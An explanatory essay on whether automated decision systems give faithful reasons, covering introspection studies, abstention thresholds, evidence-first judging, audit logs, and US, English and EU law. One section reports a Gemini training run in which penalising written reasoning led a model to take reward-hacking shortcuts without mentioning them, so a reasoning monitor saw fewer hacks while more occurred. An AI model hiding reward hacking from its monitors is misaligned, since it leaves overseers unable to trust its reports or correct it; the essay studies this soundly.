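If a model could reliably report on its activations, auditors could skip much of this work. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) argues that conversation alone cannot show whether such a report is genuine or made up. He therefore inserted the activation pattern for a known concept, such as text in capital letters, into the model and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. He calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may have made up other details in the same replies.

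Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, inserted a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text and asked three open models to identify the place. On average, the models were right 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But the researchers had selected the concepts that were easiest to locate, and when they inserted nothing, the models still reported a place in 11% to 37% of runs. The researchers used activation patching to find one group of components that affected whether a model reported a change and another that helped select the place. Resetting the first group could suppress the report even when the second still carried the location, so a model can hold the information for a correct report without giving it.

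Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question in *Can LLMs Introspect?* whether such reports concern internal states at all. They added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these cases as internal tampering, which suggests that the models detect something unusual without recognising its source.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports more favourable evidence that models trained to explain themselves can track changes in their own behaviour that the training did not cover. Still, noticing an inserted concept is much simpler than reporting that a missing date caused a refusal.

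### Who can look inside

Nearly all the experiments by outside researchers used models whose weights anyone can download. Singh and colleagues could not directly replicate Lindsey's experiment because the Claude model he tested is not accessible outside Anthropic.

Anthropic examines the internal computation of its own models before releasing them. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns an activation into text and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. In a test on a model with an implanted hidden motivation, auditors identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it. The method is expensive, and the text it produces sometimes includes made-up details. Anthropic used it in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview but released trained versions only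 for open models, so outsiders can test the method but cannot repeat those audits.

Even auditors with access to a model's internals may not be able to detect serious failures that behavioural tests miss. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable for detecting them.

An agency that built its own scoring model could give an auditor full access to it. An agency that sends case files to a commercial language model over the internet may receive only text in return. It could ask the supplier to test the model's internal computation, but would then depend on the supplier's account of its own product. Switching to an open model would let an independent auditor run the tests, but the results would apply only to that model and would not explain refusals already issued using the commercial one.

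## Designing systems that do not invent reasons

An agency that cannot look inside its supplier's model can still control what goes into the model, when the model has to answer, and what records the agency keeps. Each of these affects how easily the system can invent a reason. In a redesigned housing-benefit system, software would first check whether the file is ready for a decision. A model would answer any question that needs judgement, or pass the case to an official when its uncertainty was too high. The system would record the evidence before the verdict and log every step as it happened.

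### Sending defective files back

The benefit rules determine what to check. If they require a move-in date, ordinary code can test whether the box is blank. The software has to store the blank as a blank. If it enters a zero or an average instead, later steps cannot distinguish that value from one the applicant gave.

Bank averages rarely match the income on a form to the euro, so returning every mismatch would delay many people needlessly. The software can instead apply the rule to each figure. If the income on the form is €1,450 and the bank statements average €1,720, only the first figure is below the €1,600 limit, so the conflict could change the outcome. If the statements averaged €1,550, the applicant would qualify on either figure, and the file could go ahead.

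The agency therefore asks the applicant for the date and why the statements show €270 a month more than the form. If the applicant supplies the date and proves that the extra money is a friend's loan repayment, which the rules do not count as income, the applicant qualifies. The old letter about the income limit would have given a reason that neither produced the decision nor justified it.

The checks also show that the original model does not enforce the limit. It refused only files with both defects, and the checks now stop those files from reaching it. It would therefore grant every application it receives, including those from people far above the limit. The agency would do better to enforce the limit with one line of code that anyone can read.

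Ordinary code misses some defects. Two records can agree and both be wrong, and the answer "my brother stays with me" fills in a box without establishing whether the brother lives there. A language model could look for such gaps in free text, but in the Colorado study by Afane and colleagues, instructing GPT 5.2 to withhold decisions when critical facts were missing made it much less accurate on complete cases. An agency could limit this loss of accuracy by using ordinary code to find blank fields and verify sums. Cases that depend on an unclear rule have to go to an official with the authority to interpret it.

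Some applicants will never reply. If the agency closes their files after a month, it has in effect refused them and should count them as refusals in its statistics.

### Chow's rule

Suppose the file with the brother passes the checks, and a model estimates the probability that he lives in the flat. The agency has to set the confidence level required for an automated decision. Below that level, the system can refer the case to a person, which is called *abstention*. This is worthwhile when the burden of a referral is smaller than the harm from the errors it prevents.

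*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard solution for deciding when to refer a case, known as Chow's rule. An error has a loss of 1, a correct decision has a loss of 0 and a referral has a loss of *c*. If the most probable label has probability *p*, choosing it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The system should therefore refer the case when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, which means when *p* is below 1 − *c*.

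With a referral penalty *c* of 0.2, the threshold for deciding is a probability of 0.8. At a 51% probability that the brother lives there, deciding has an expected penalty of 0.49, so the system refers the case. At 99%, the expected penalty is 0.01, so it decides. If *c* were above 0.5, a system choosing between two labels would never refer a case, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 50%.

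Different errors are rarely equally serious. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to wrongly refusing an eligible tenant, 0.5 to wrongly paying an ineligible one and, as before, 0.2 to a referral. If *q* is the probability that the tenant is eligible, the expected loss is *q* for refusing and 0.5(1 − *q*) for paying. The system should refuse when *q* is below 20%, pay when it is above 60%, and refer everything in between.

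Chow's rule gives the best result only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible in practice. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it reports 85%, deciding those cases gives an average loss of 0.30 per case, more than the loss from referring them. Charoenphakdee and colleagues say such probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks.

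Their own method avoids estimating the exact probability. Applying Chow's rule at *c* = 0.2 requires only determining whether the probability is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.96 does not matter. They train two classifiers with different penalties for the two kinds of error, so that one outputs "lives there" only above 0.8 and the other does so above 0.2. The system uses their shared output when they agree and refers the case when they disagree. Either classifier can still put a case on the wrong side of its threshold.

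An agency may not know its costs either. The 2018 paper avoids this problem by limiting the share of cases that the system may refer to a person, which also suits an office with few staff. But once the office reaches its limit, the system has to decide cases it would otherwise have referred, and the letters for those cases need the most scrutiny.

### Why confidence cannot replace the checks

A model can assign a very high probability to a decision even when the file is incomplete. Suppose officials refused 95% of past applications with a blank move-in date, mostly because the applicants never answered a reminder. A model trained on those decisions would give a new application with a blank date a 95% probability of refusal, well above the 80% threshold. The applicant may still be eligible, and a phone call could establish that. The probability is based on how officials decided similar files,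 so it doesn't show that this file contains the facts the rule requires.

Default values make missing information harder to notice, since a file in which software has entered "0 children" looks complete. A low probability can trigger a referral, but the official cannot tell from it what to ask.

### Who waits

The cost *c* should include the applicant's wait as well as the official's time. An agency that counts only its own staff costs might set *c* at 0.05 and refer every case below 95%, leaving many tenants without rent money while they wait.

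Some groups may also wait longer than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models may be less certain about women and people from racialised communities, partly because training data under-represents them. If an agency referred 10% of one group and 30% of another, and each referral took 21 days, the average delay would be 2.1 days for the first group and 6.3 for the second, even if officials then treated everyone alike. In criminal sentencing, the setting the paper discusses, a referral means the judge decides without the model, so whether it helps the defendant depends on how well the judge decides alone.

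When a system abstains on some cases, its errors on the rest can still be uneven between groups. In an experiment on income prediction, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) compared groups by their false-negative rate, the share of high earners whom the system wrongly classed as low earners. When the system abstained only on uncertain cases, the rate differed by 0.4 between white men and Black women. When it also abstained on predictions at high risk of being unfair, the largest difference between groups fell to 0.2.

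An institution could also abuse referrals by citing uncertainty to put off people it would rather not serve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes this as "strategic abstention". An auditor could look for this by comparing referral rates between groups and checking whether the same threshold applied to everyone.

### Evidence before the verdict

When the system does decide, it should first write down the facts that the rules require and where each one appears in the file. A separate step then reaches the verdict from that record alone. For the housing applicant, the record would contain the countable income of €1,450, the limit of €1,600, the move-in date and the supporting documents. A program can confirm that each quotation occurs in the file. If the verdict step is ordinary code that compares two numbers, the record and the code together faithfully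 explain how the verdict followed from the record.

The benefit is less certain when a language model performs both steps. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested evidence-first instructions on five open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models acted as judges. Each saw a document and two summaries of it, chose the better summary or declared a tie, and explained the verdict. The researchers built a new set of 1,000 summaries for the purpose, on subjects from business to mathematics, and varied only the labels:

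1. The judge saw no labels.
2. "True" labels marked one summary as a language model's and the other as the work of an older program that extracts sentences from the document.
3. The same two labels appeared the wrong way round.
4. Placebo labels looked credible but carried no information.
5. The judge decided with swapped labels and then learned the "true" ones.

In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so one of the "true" labels was false. The researchers did this because the judges otherwise preferred the language model's summary almost every time, apparently for its quality. Two people compared 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92, so a good judge should usually have declared a tie too.

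The researchers compared three procedures. In the baseline, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, the judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, *Proof-Before-Preference*, the judge had to write notes on the same four criteria, with supporting quotations but no verdict. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion using only these notes, which it could no longer change, and the totals determined the verdict.

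The table gives the average results of the five judges per 1,000 comparisons. The baseline produced no ties.

| Labels | Baseline: first summary chosen | Criteria: first summary chosen | Criteria: ties | Proof-Before-Preference: first summary chosen | Proof-Before-Preference: ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 145 | 763 | 54 | 893 |
| "True" | 922 | 786 | 144 | 58 | 887 |
| Swapped | 862 | 781 | 140 | 57 | 887 |
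| Placebo | 758 | 577 | 158 | 59 | 886 |

Labels of any type disrupted the verdicts under the first two procedures but hardly affected those under Proof-Before-Preference. It is less clear that the verdicts *followed* the labels. Swapping the labels should have moved the judges' choices to the second summary, but the baseline judges still chose the first summary 862 times. For three of the five judges, the counts were identical under "true" and swapped labels. Tapwal and colleagues report randomising the order of the summaries, so a habit of choosing whichever came first should not explain this.

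When the researchers revealed the "true" labels after a verdict, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the baseline, 76% to 82% with criteria and 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference. The judges may have changed some verdicts simply because they were corrected, whatever the correction said. Under the baseline, Mistral-7B had chosen the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons with swapped labels. If it did so here too, the 76% of verdicts it changed all moved away from the summary that the researchers had just identified as the language model's.

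### Measuring how far verdicts and explanations follow labels

Tapwal and colleagues summarise the verdicts in three scores. One of these, the *equality detection rate*, is the share of equivalent pairs that a judge calls ties when it sees no labels. It was 0 for the baseline, 0.71 to 0.84 with criteria and 0.82 to 0.94 with Proof-Before-Preference.

*Neutrality deviation* measures how strongly a judge without labels favours one of the two summaries. It equals |2*a* − 1| × (1 − *t*), where *a* is the first summary's share of the verdicts that are not ties and *t* is the share of ties. Under the baseline, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first summary 470 times out of 1,000 and scored 0.06. Every judge scored 0.005 or less under Proof-Before-Preference, but ties automatically lower the score. A judge that declared ties 94% of the time and chose the first summary in all other cases would also score 0.06.

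*Label anchoring in outcomes* compares verdicts with and without labels. It divides the shift towards the label's favoured verdict by the sum of the shifts towards that verdict, towards its opposite and into ties. Under "true" labels it was 1.00 for every baseline judge, 0.91 to 1.00 with criteria and 0 to 0.77 with Proof-Before-Preference. The 0.77, from Qwen2.5-7B, is less alarming than it looks because the favoured verdict gained only 10 comparisons in 1,000 and the opposite verdict gained 3.

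The researchers analysed explanations only from comparisons in which the labels had left the verdict unchanged, where a check for changed verdicts would have missed any effect. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured whether it was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. The share closer to the favoured label was about 43% for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 10% for the other three. For the two susceptible judges, placebo labels had about as much effect as the others.

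The explanations also changed a great deal overall. The paper reports a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between those written with and without labels, but this figure is doubtful because 0.5 on its scale already means that two texts are unrelated. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be closer than that. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

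In two further tests, the researchers either padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone, without changing its content.

| Result (range across judges) | Baseline | Criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts shifted towards the padded summary | 4% to 11% | 9% to 14% | 0% to 2% |
| Explanations in line with the padding | 30% to 55% | 48% to 70% | 15% to 26% |
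| Verdicts shifted towards the confident summary | 4% to 11% | 8% to 14% | 0% to 2% |
| Explanations in line with the confident tone | 48% to 67% | 50% to 70% | 18% to 26% |

The judges were more susceptible when they wrote about criteria before the verdict than when they gave the verdict straight away. They may, for example, have credited an answer with completeness when it was merely longer. Reasoning first is therefore not enough to prevent rationalisation, and the advantage of Proof-Before-Preference must come from something else, such as its required quotations, separate scoring or tendency to declare ties.

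Proof-Before-Preference's tendency to declare ties is the main reason for caution. A judge that always declared a tie would be unaffected by labels, but it would also be useless. Ties were nearly always right for the pairs in this study, but Tapwal and colleagues do not report how often the method finds the better summary when one is clearly better. In a benefits office, the equivalent of a tie would be a referral, so a system that resisted cues in the same way could cause long waits. The study also covers only one task and gives no confidence intervals. Tapwal and colleagues regard resistance to cues as necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient.

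### Slanted notes

Locking the notes stops a judge from rewriting them to suit the verdict, but the judge may have favoured a verdict before writing the first note. The printed prompt for Proof-Before-Preference shows the labels with the summaries, so a label can influence which passages the judge quotes. The judge is also supposed to score from the notes alone, but the full texts remain in view, and only the prompt's instruction keeps the judge from using them.

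A record can be slanted even if every note in it is true. In the housing case, a model biased towards refusal could record the bank average of €1,720 and leave out the form and the loan repayments. The verdict "over the limit" would then follow correctly from the record. Accurate quotations do little to prevent this, since Zhou and Joachims could find true reasons for either outcome in most of their court cases. Choosing which facts to record may already determine the decision, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's invented film review.

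An agency can make slanting harder in several ways:

- Write the list of required entries in advance. If the record must contain the income from every source in the file, the model cannot drop the form.
- Remove names, labels and earlier decisions before the model writes the notes.
- Give the verdict step only the notes, so that it has no access to the file.
- Have the model write the notes again with an irrelevant cue changed. If the selection of facts changes with it, the notes are slanted.

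A fixed list works well for incomes and dates. It is harder to write one for a question such as whether a pay cut was "unreasonable", because choosing the relevant facts is most of the judgement. In such cases, a second note-writer told to look for evidence on the other side might help, although it could also produce conflicts that an official has to resolve.

### A log that shows later additions

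A record made before the verdict is useful to an appeal panel only if the panel can tell when the system made it. The agency can keep a log, which some laws also require, in which software adds entries with the time and never overwrites them. For the housing applicant it might read:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:14 | Received form income €1,450, bank average €1,720, move-in date blank. Defaults used: none. |
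| 3 March, 09:14 | Checks failed: date missing; income figures on different sides of the limit. Returned with two questions. |
| 11 March, 16:40 | Received move-in date and proof of €270 a month in loan repayments. |
| 11 March, 16:41 | Evidence locked: countable income €1,450, limit €1,600, move-in date. Rules version 12. |
| 11 March, 16:41 | Verdict: grant. Reason: countable income below the limit. |

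If a model had contributed, the log would also need its version, the prompt, the settings, the probability it returned and the threshold that applied. Piernot (2026) writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but leave out the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds and any later processing. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so without a record of versions it may be impossible to establish which configuration produced a disputed result. Different companies may also hold different parts of the evidence.

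The software can make tampering detectable by storing a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry then changes every later code. The agency should regularly deposit the latest code with an outside body, because otherwise the agency could alter an entry and recalculate all the codes that follow.

Suppose an official adds "applicant failed to cooperate" to a refused file after the applicant appeals. The log would show that this reason was added weeks after the decision. The date would not settle whether it was the real reason, but the log also records the exact input, system version and settings, so an auditor can rerun the decision and test the reason on altered copies of the file.

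### Training models to give true reasons

These measures all constrain a model from outside. Developers can also try to change what it writes by training it, and the results depend on what the training rewards.

Chow's rule suggests a simple reward for abstention. If a correct decision earns 1 point, an error 0 and a referral 0.8, a model that is 70% sure would average 0.7 points by deciding, so it does better by referring the case. When a referral earns nothing, guessing has a higher expected score than referring whenever the model has any chance of being right. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' suspicion about why reasoning models give definite answers to unanswerable questions.

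Developers can reward a model when the reasons it states match what it does, as Pres and colleagues did for a model's descriptions of its own refusal rules. The reward has to depend on how well those reasons match the model's decisions on other cases, because if people reward reasons for looking right, the model learns to write reasons that are merely plausible.

Penalising bad reasons is riskier, as a training run at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the run penalised *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

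Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% drop was in how often words related to hacking appeared. Over the same period, features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, when in fact it had grown. If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

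In a comparable run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it comes from only one small run, which did not contribute to any released model. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that earlier experiments gave inconsistent results on whether reinforcement learning makes written reasoning less informative. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

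The commentary *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake. If developers use an affected model's reasoning to start training the next one, the new model could partly inherit the habit of producing misleading reasoning.

A benefits agency could create the same pressure without noticing. Suppose caseworkers rate draft letters, and the supplier trains the model on the ratings. Letters that give "income above the limit" as the reason would probably score well, while a letter stating that the model reacted to a blank date would attract complaints. After enough training, the model might stop giving blank dates as a reason even if they still led to refusals. Caseworkers who see an odd reason should therefore report it as a fault in the decision procedure,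 and the agency should keep their ratings of the reason's wording out of the training data.

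## What the law requires of reasons for automated decisions

Several laws restrict the reasons an organisation may give for an automated decision, but few specify how to build a system that doesn't produce made-up reasons. Some hold the organisation to the reason it stated at the time, whether or not that reason caused the decision. Others require an account of what the system actually did, and some require only general information about the system. The laws also apply to different bodies, so a court would disregard a reason that a government agency first gave after the decision, while a company may be permitted to give one.

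### The *Chenery* rule

The main American restriction on reasons given after a decision comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission, a federal regulator, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. According to the dissent, they paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million under the plan. The Commission found no fraud, but it approved the plan only on condition that the managers gave up these shares for the purchase price plus 4% interest, while other shareholders exchanged theirs for new stock. It said it was applying principles of fairness that courts had already established.

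The Supreme Court found no such principle in the earlier cases. The Commission's lawyers then argued instead that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule for managers. The Court accepted that the Commission might have been entitled to make such a rule, but the Commission had not done so when it decided the case. Judges had to assess the order by the grounds in the Commission's record, "not by what it might have done".

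Appeal courts treat lower courts more leniently than they treat agencies, and uphold a correct result even if the judge gave the wrong reason for it. The Supreme Court explained that some policy judgements belong to the agency alone, so a court that supplied a missing one would be making the agency's decision for it. Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress did not state.

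After the managers won, the Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result with a new rationale. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947). The rule therefore allows an agency to make the same decision again for new reasons, though it cannot use those reasons to defend the old decision.

### New reasons from a new official

The US Supreme Court applied the rule to officials who change their explanation during a lawsuit in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had entered the United States as children. The acting head of the department ended it in September 2017, and the only reason she gave was that it was unlawful. A district court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide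 a fuller one.

Her successor responded in June 2018 with three reasons: the programme was unlawful, its legality was at least doubtful, and there were policy grounds for ending it, such as sending a message that the government would enforce immigration law. The Supreme Court refused to consider the second and third reasons because neither appeared in the original memorandum.

The Court explained that an agency whose first explanation fails has two options. It can give a fuller account of its reasoning at the time, elaborating on the original reasons but not adding others. Or it can make a new decision for new reasons, if it follows the procedures for a new decision. The successor had chosen the first option. Because the problem was "the timing, not the speaker", it made no difference that the new reasons came from a senior official and not from a lawyer in court.

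The Court then examined the original memorandum and struck down the decision. Even if the programme's work permits and other benefits were unlawful, the memorandum gave no reason for also ending the protection from deportation.

The rule applies only where a court can review the decision. Courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, for example. The rule also binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover banks or telephone companies, and state benefits offices are governed mainly by state law.

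### Timely but false, or late but true

*Chenery* concerns when an agency gave a reason, not whether that reason produced the decision. If the housing agency were federal, a court would review the refusal on the ground its letter gave at the time, "income above the limit". The court might uphold the refusal if the benefit rules give bank statements priority over the form, even though the limit had no effect on the model's output.

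The engineer's account of the conflicting figures and the missing date would be faithful, but it would come too late for the agency to use it to defend the refusal. The applicant might still try to use it as evidence that the letter was wrong.

| | Given with the decision | Given after a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful reason | The court reviews it | The court disregards it unless it elaborates on the original reason |
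| Rationalisation | The court reviews it unless someone shows that it is a pretext | The court disregards it unless it passes for an elaboration |

American courts occasionally question whether a reason given at the time of a decision was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court concluded that this reason was contrived, because the record showed that the Secretary of Commerce had wanted the question long before he obtained the Justice Department request he relied on. Someone refused a benefit will rarely have such a detailed record of how officials reached their decision. If the decision came from a model, a log of its inputs, version and settings could serve the same purpose.

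It is less clear how a court would apply the exception for elaboration to a learned model. If a letter said only "refused after an automated assessment", the agency could rerun the saved model on the saved file and on altered copies, which would arguably recover the original basis of the decision. If the agency instead gave a language model the file and the outcome and asked it to explain the decision, the explanation would be new reasoning, even if it fitted the file well.

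*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, considers how courts would review agencies that use machine learning to write general rules. In one hypothetical case, a model predicts that drugs with a certain combination of features will harm children. The US drug regulator cannot tell why, but the model has predicted harm well in tests, so the regulator requires extra testing of such drugs. The note concludes that agencies could probably satisfy a court by documenting how they designed, trained and tested the model. Such evidence may justify relying on the model, but it does not explain why the model singled out those features. The note also warns that formal compliance will sometimes fall short of the law's aims of transparency, accountability and rationality.

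In practice, the *Chenery* rule requires an agency to give an adequate reason when it makes a decision, but rarely requires that reason to be faithful. A reviewing court checks the reason only if someone sues, and it relies mostly on the agency's own record.

### Late reasons in English courts

English courts apply a similar restriction to public authorities. In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, which the Court of Appeal decided in November 1995, a man who had moved from Greece applied for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to corroborate his account, received no reply, and refused to house him because it found him intentionally homeless. After he challenged the refusal, the responsible officer stated in an affidavit that the true reason, which differed from the one in the decision letter, was that the man had accommodation available in Greece.

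The Court of Appeal held that the council could not change its reasons in this way. The officer presented the new reason as the true one, so the case shows even more clearly than *Regents* that a court may exclude a late reason without finding it false. The officer's statement also did not help the council, because it amounted to an admission that the letter had misstated why the council refused him.

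The court did allow some later evidence about a decision. For example, an authority may use it to correct a copying error, restore a word left out by accident or clarify ambiguous language. In general, later evidence should clarify or confirm the stated reasons, not replace or contradict them. By that standard, a housing office could correct a mistyped income figure in its letter, but it could not replace "income above the limit" with "move-in date missing".

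English judges may also leave a flawed decision in place if the authority would clearly decide the same way again. The Court of Appeal said that reasons first given after a lawsuit has started should lead to this result only in very exceptional cases. In *Leung v Imperial College* (2002), a judge added that courts should also consider whether admitting late evidence would be just.

Like *Chenery*, *Ermakov* requires an authority to defend its decision on the reason it gave at the time, but it does not require anyone to test whether that reason was faithful. The mismatch between the stated and actual reasons in *Ermakov* came to light because the officer volunteered it. With an automated system, a mismatch would be unlikely to come to light unless the authority had kept records that revealed it.

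### A refused phone contract

European data protection law comes closer to requiring faithful explanations, and it covers companies as well as public bodies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets people request information from an organisation that processes their personal data. For automated decisions, Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

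In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided how much this includes. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by a credit-scoring company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough.

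When CK asked for an explanation, the company sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the score indicated very good credit. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose more, and the company objected that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019, a federal court ruled that the company had broken the law by failing to provide meaningful information or adequately explain why it could not. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had already done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more.

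CK took the city to court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to say what the company had to provide. The expert listed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To make the explanation checkable, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the law required this much. It pointed out that if CK could not check the explanation, a company could give her false information.

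The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. An account of how such systems usually work, or of a calculation the company did not use in the decision, would not meet this standard. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself, but a company must still explain its system even if it is complex.

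This requires a faithful explanation, though necessarily a simplified one. The housing agency's letter would fail this requirement because its model did not apply the income limit. "Your income figures disagreed and your move-in date was missing" would come much closer to meeting it.

On the contradictory credit scores, the Court held that CK was entitled to the profile prepared for the phone operator if the mismatch arose because the company had never given it to her. Any explanation of why the two results differed would also be part of the "meaningful information". If the Vienna court confirmed the difference, the company therefore had to explain how it had reached the result behind the refusal, and could not explain the more favourable score instead.

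The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and here too a company could pick one that is true but misleading. For example, it could tell the housing applicant that a bank average of €1,450 would have secured the benefit. The judgment as a whole should rule this out, since the company has to describe the principles it applied. But the Court gave no method for choosing among several true statements.

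### Trade secrets and who can check

The company could not refuse outright to explain the decision by citing trade secrecy. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that this requirement ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

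An authority or court can therefore see evidence that the person cannot. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, which could include a copy of the model or enough access to test it. Courts can appoint experts, as the Vienna court did. The judgment gives people like CK a right to check that the personal data used were correct. But a company can misdescribe how it used accurate data, and the judgment does not guarantee that people will receive enough information to verify an explanation themselves.

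Enforcement is also slow. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna.

### Decisions made only by machines

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

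The word "solely" limits this protection, because an organisation can argue that Article 22 does not apply if an official makes the final decision. But in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company relies heavily on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. The organisation that calculated the score, which is usually the only one able to explain it, therefore cannot avoid its duties just because the other company sent the refusal.

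Authorities can fine organisations that break these rules. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, Uber's software automatically blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or customer reviews that were too low. Some blocks were temporary, but persistently low reviews could lead to a permanent one. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber.

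The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. The investigation began after a human rights group submitted complaints from 171 drivers in France to the French authority. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022. The authority says that Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision.

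The second violation concerned Article 13, which requires organisations to tell people about automated decision-making when collecting their data. This duty covers information about the system in general, and a company could fulfil it before making any decisions. The published summary does not accuse Uber of giving drivers false reasons, so the fine was not a penalty for rationalisation. The case matters more for the question of who can check a company's practices, since a regulator acting on many complaints investigated what individual drivers could observe only from outside.

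### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final choice. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and those that assess people's creditworthiness.

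Article 86 presumably requires a faithful account of the system's role, since an organisation that misstated the role would hardly be explaining it. It is less clear how far "the main elements of the decision" must include the causes of the model's output. An agency might argue that the main elements were the income, the limit and the result, which are exactly what its misleading letter contained. The applicant would have a better argument under the CJEU's wording for the GDPR, "actually applied". Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

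The Act's logging duties provide evidence rather than reasons. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the supplier and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Public authorities can obtain these logs, but the Act gives the person affected no general right to them. CK's dispute lasted much longer than six months, so a log deleted after the minimum period would have been gone long before any court could use it to test an explanation.

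Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes it as partly in application, with full effect in 2028. The dates now stand as follows, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*:

| Duties | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
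| High-risk systems listed by use, such as benefits and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Remaining high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products | August 2028 |

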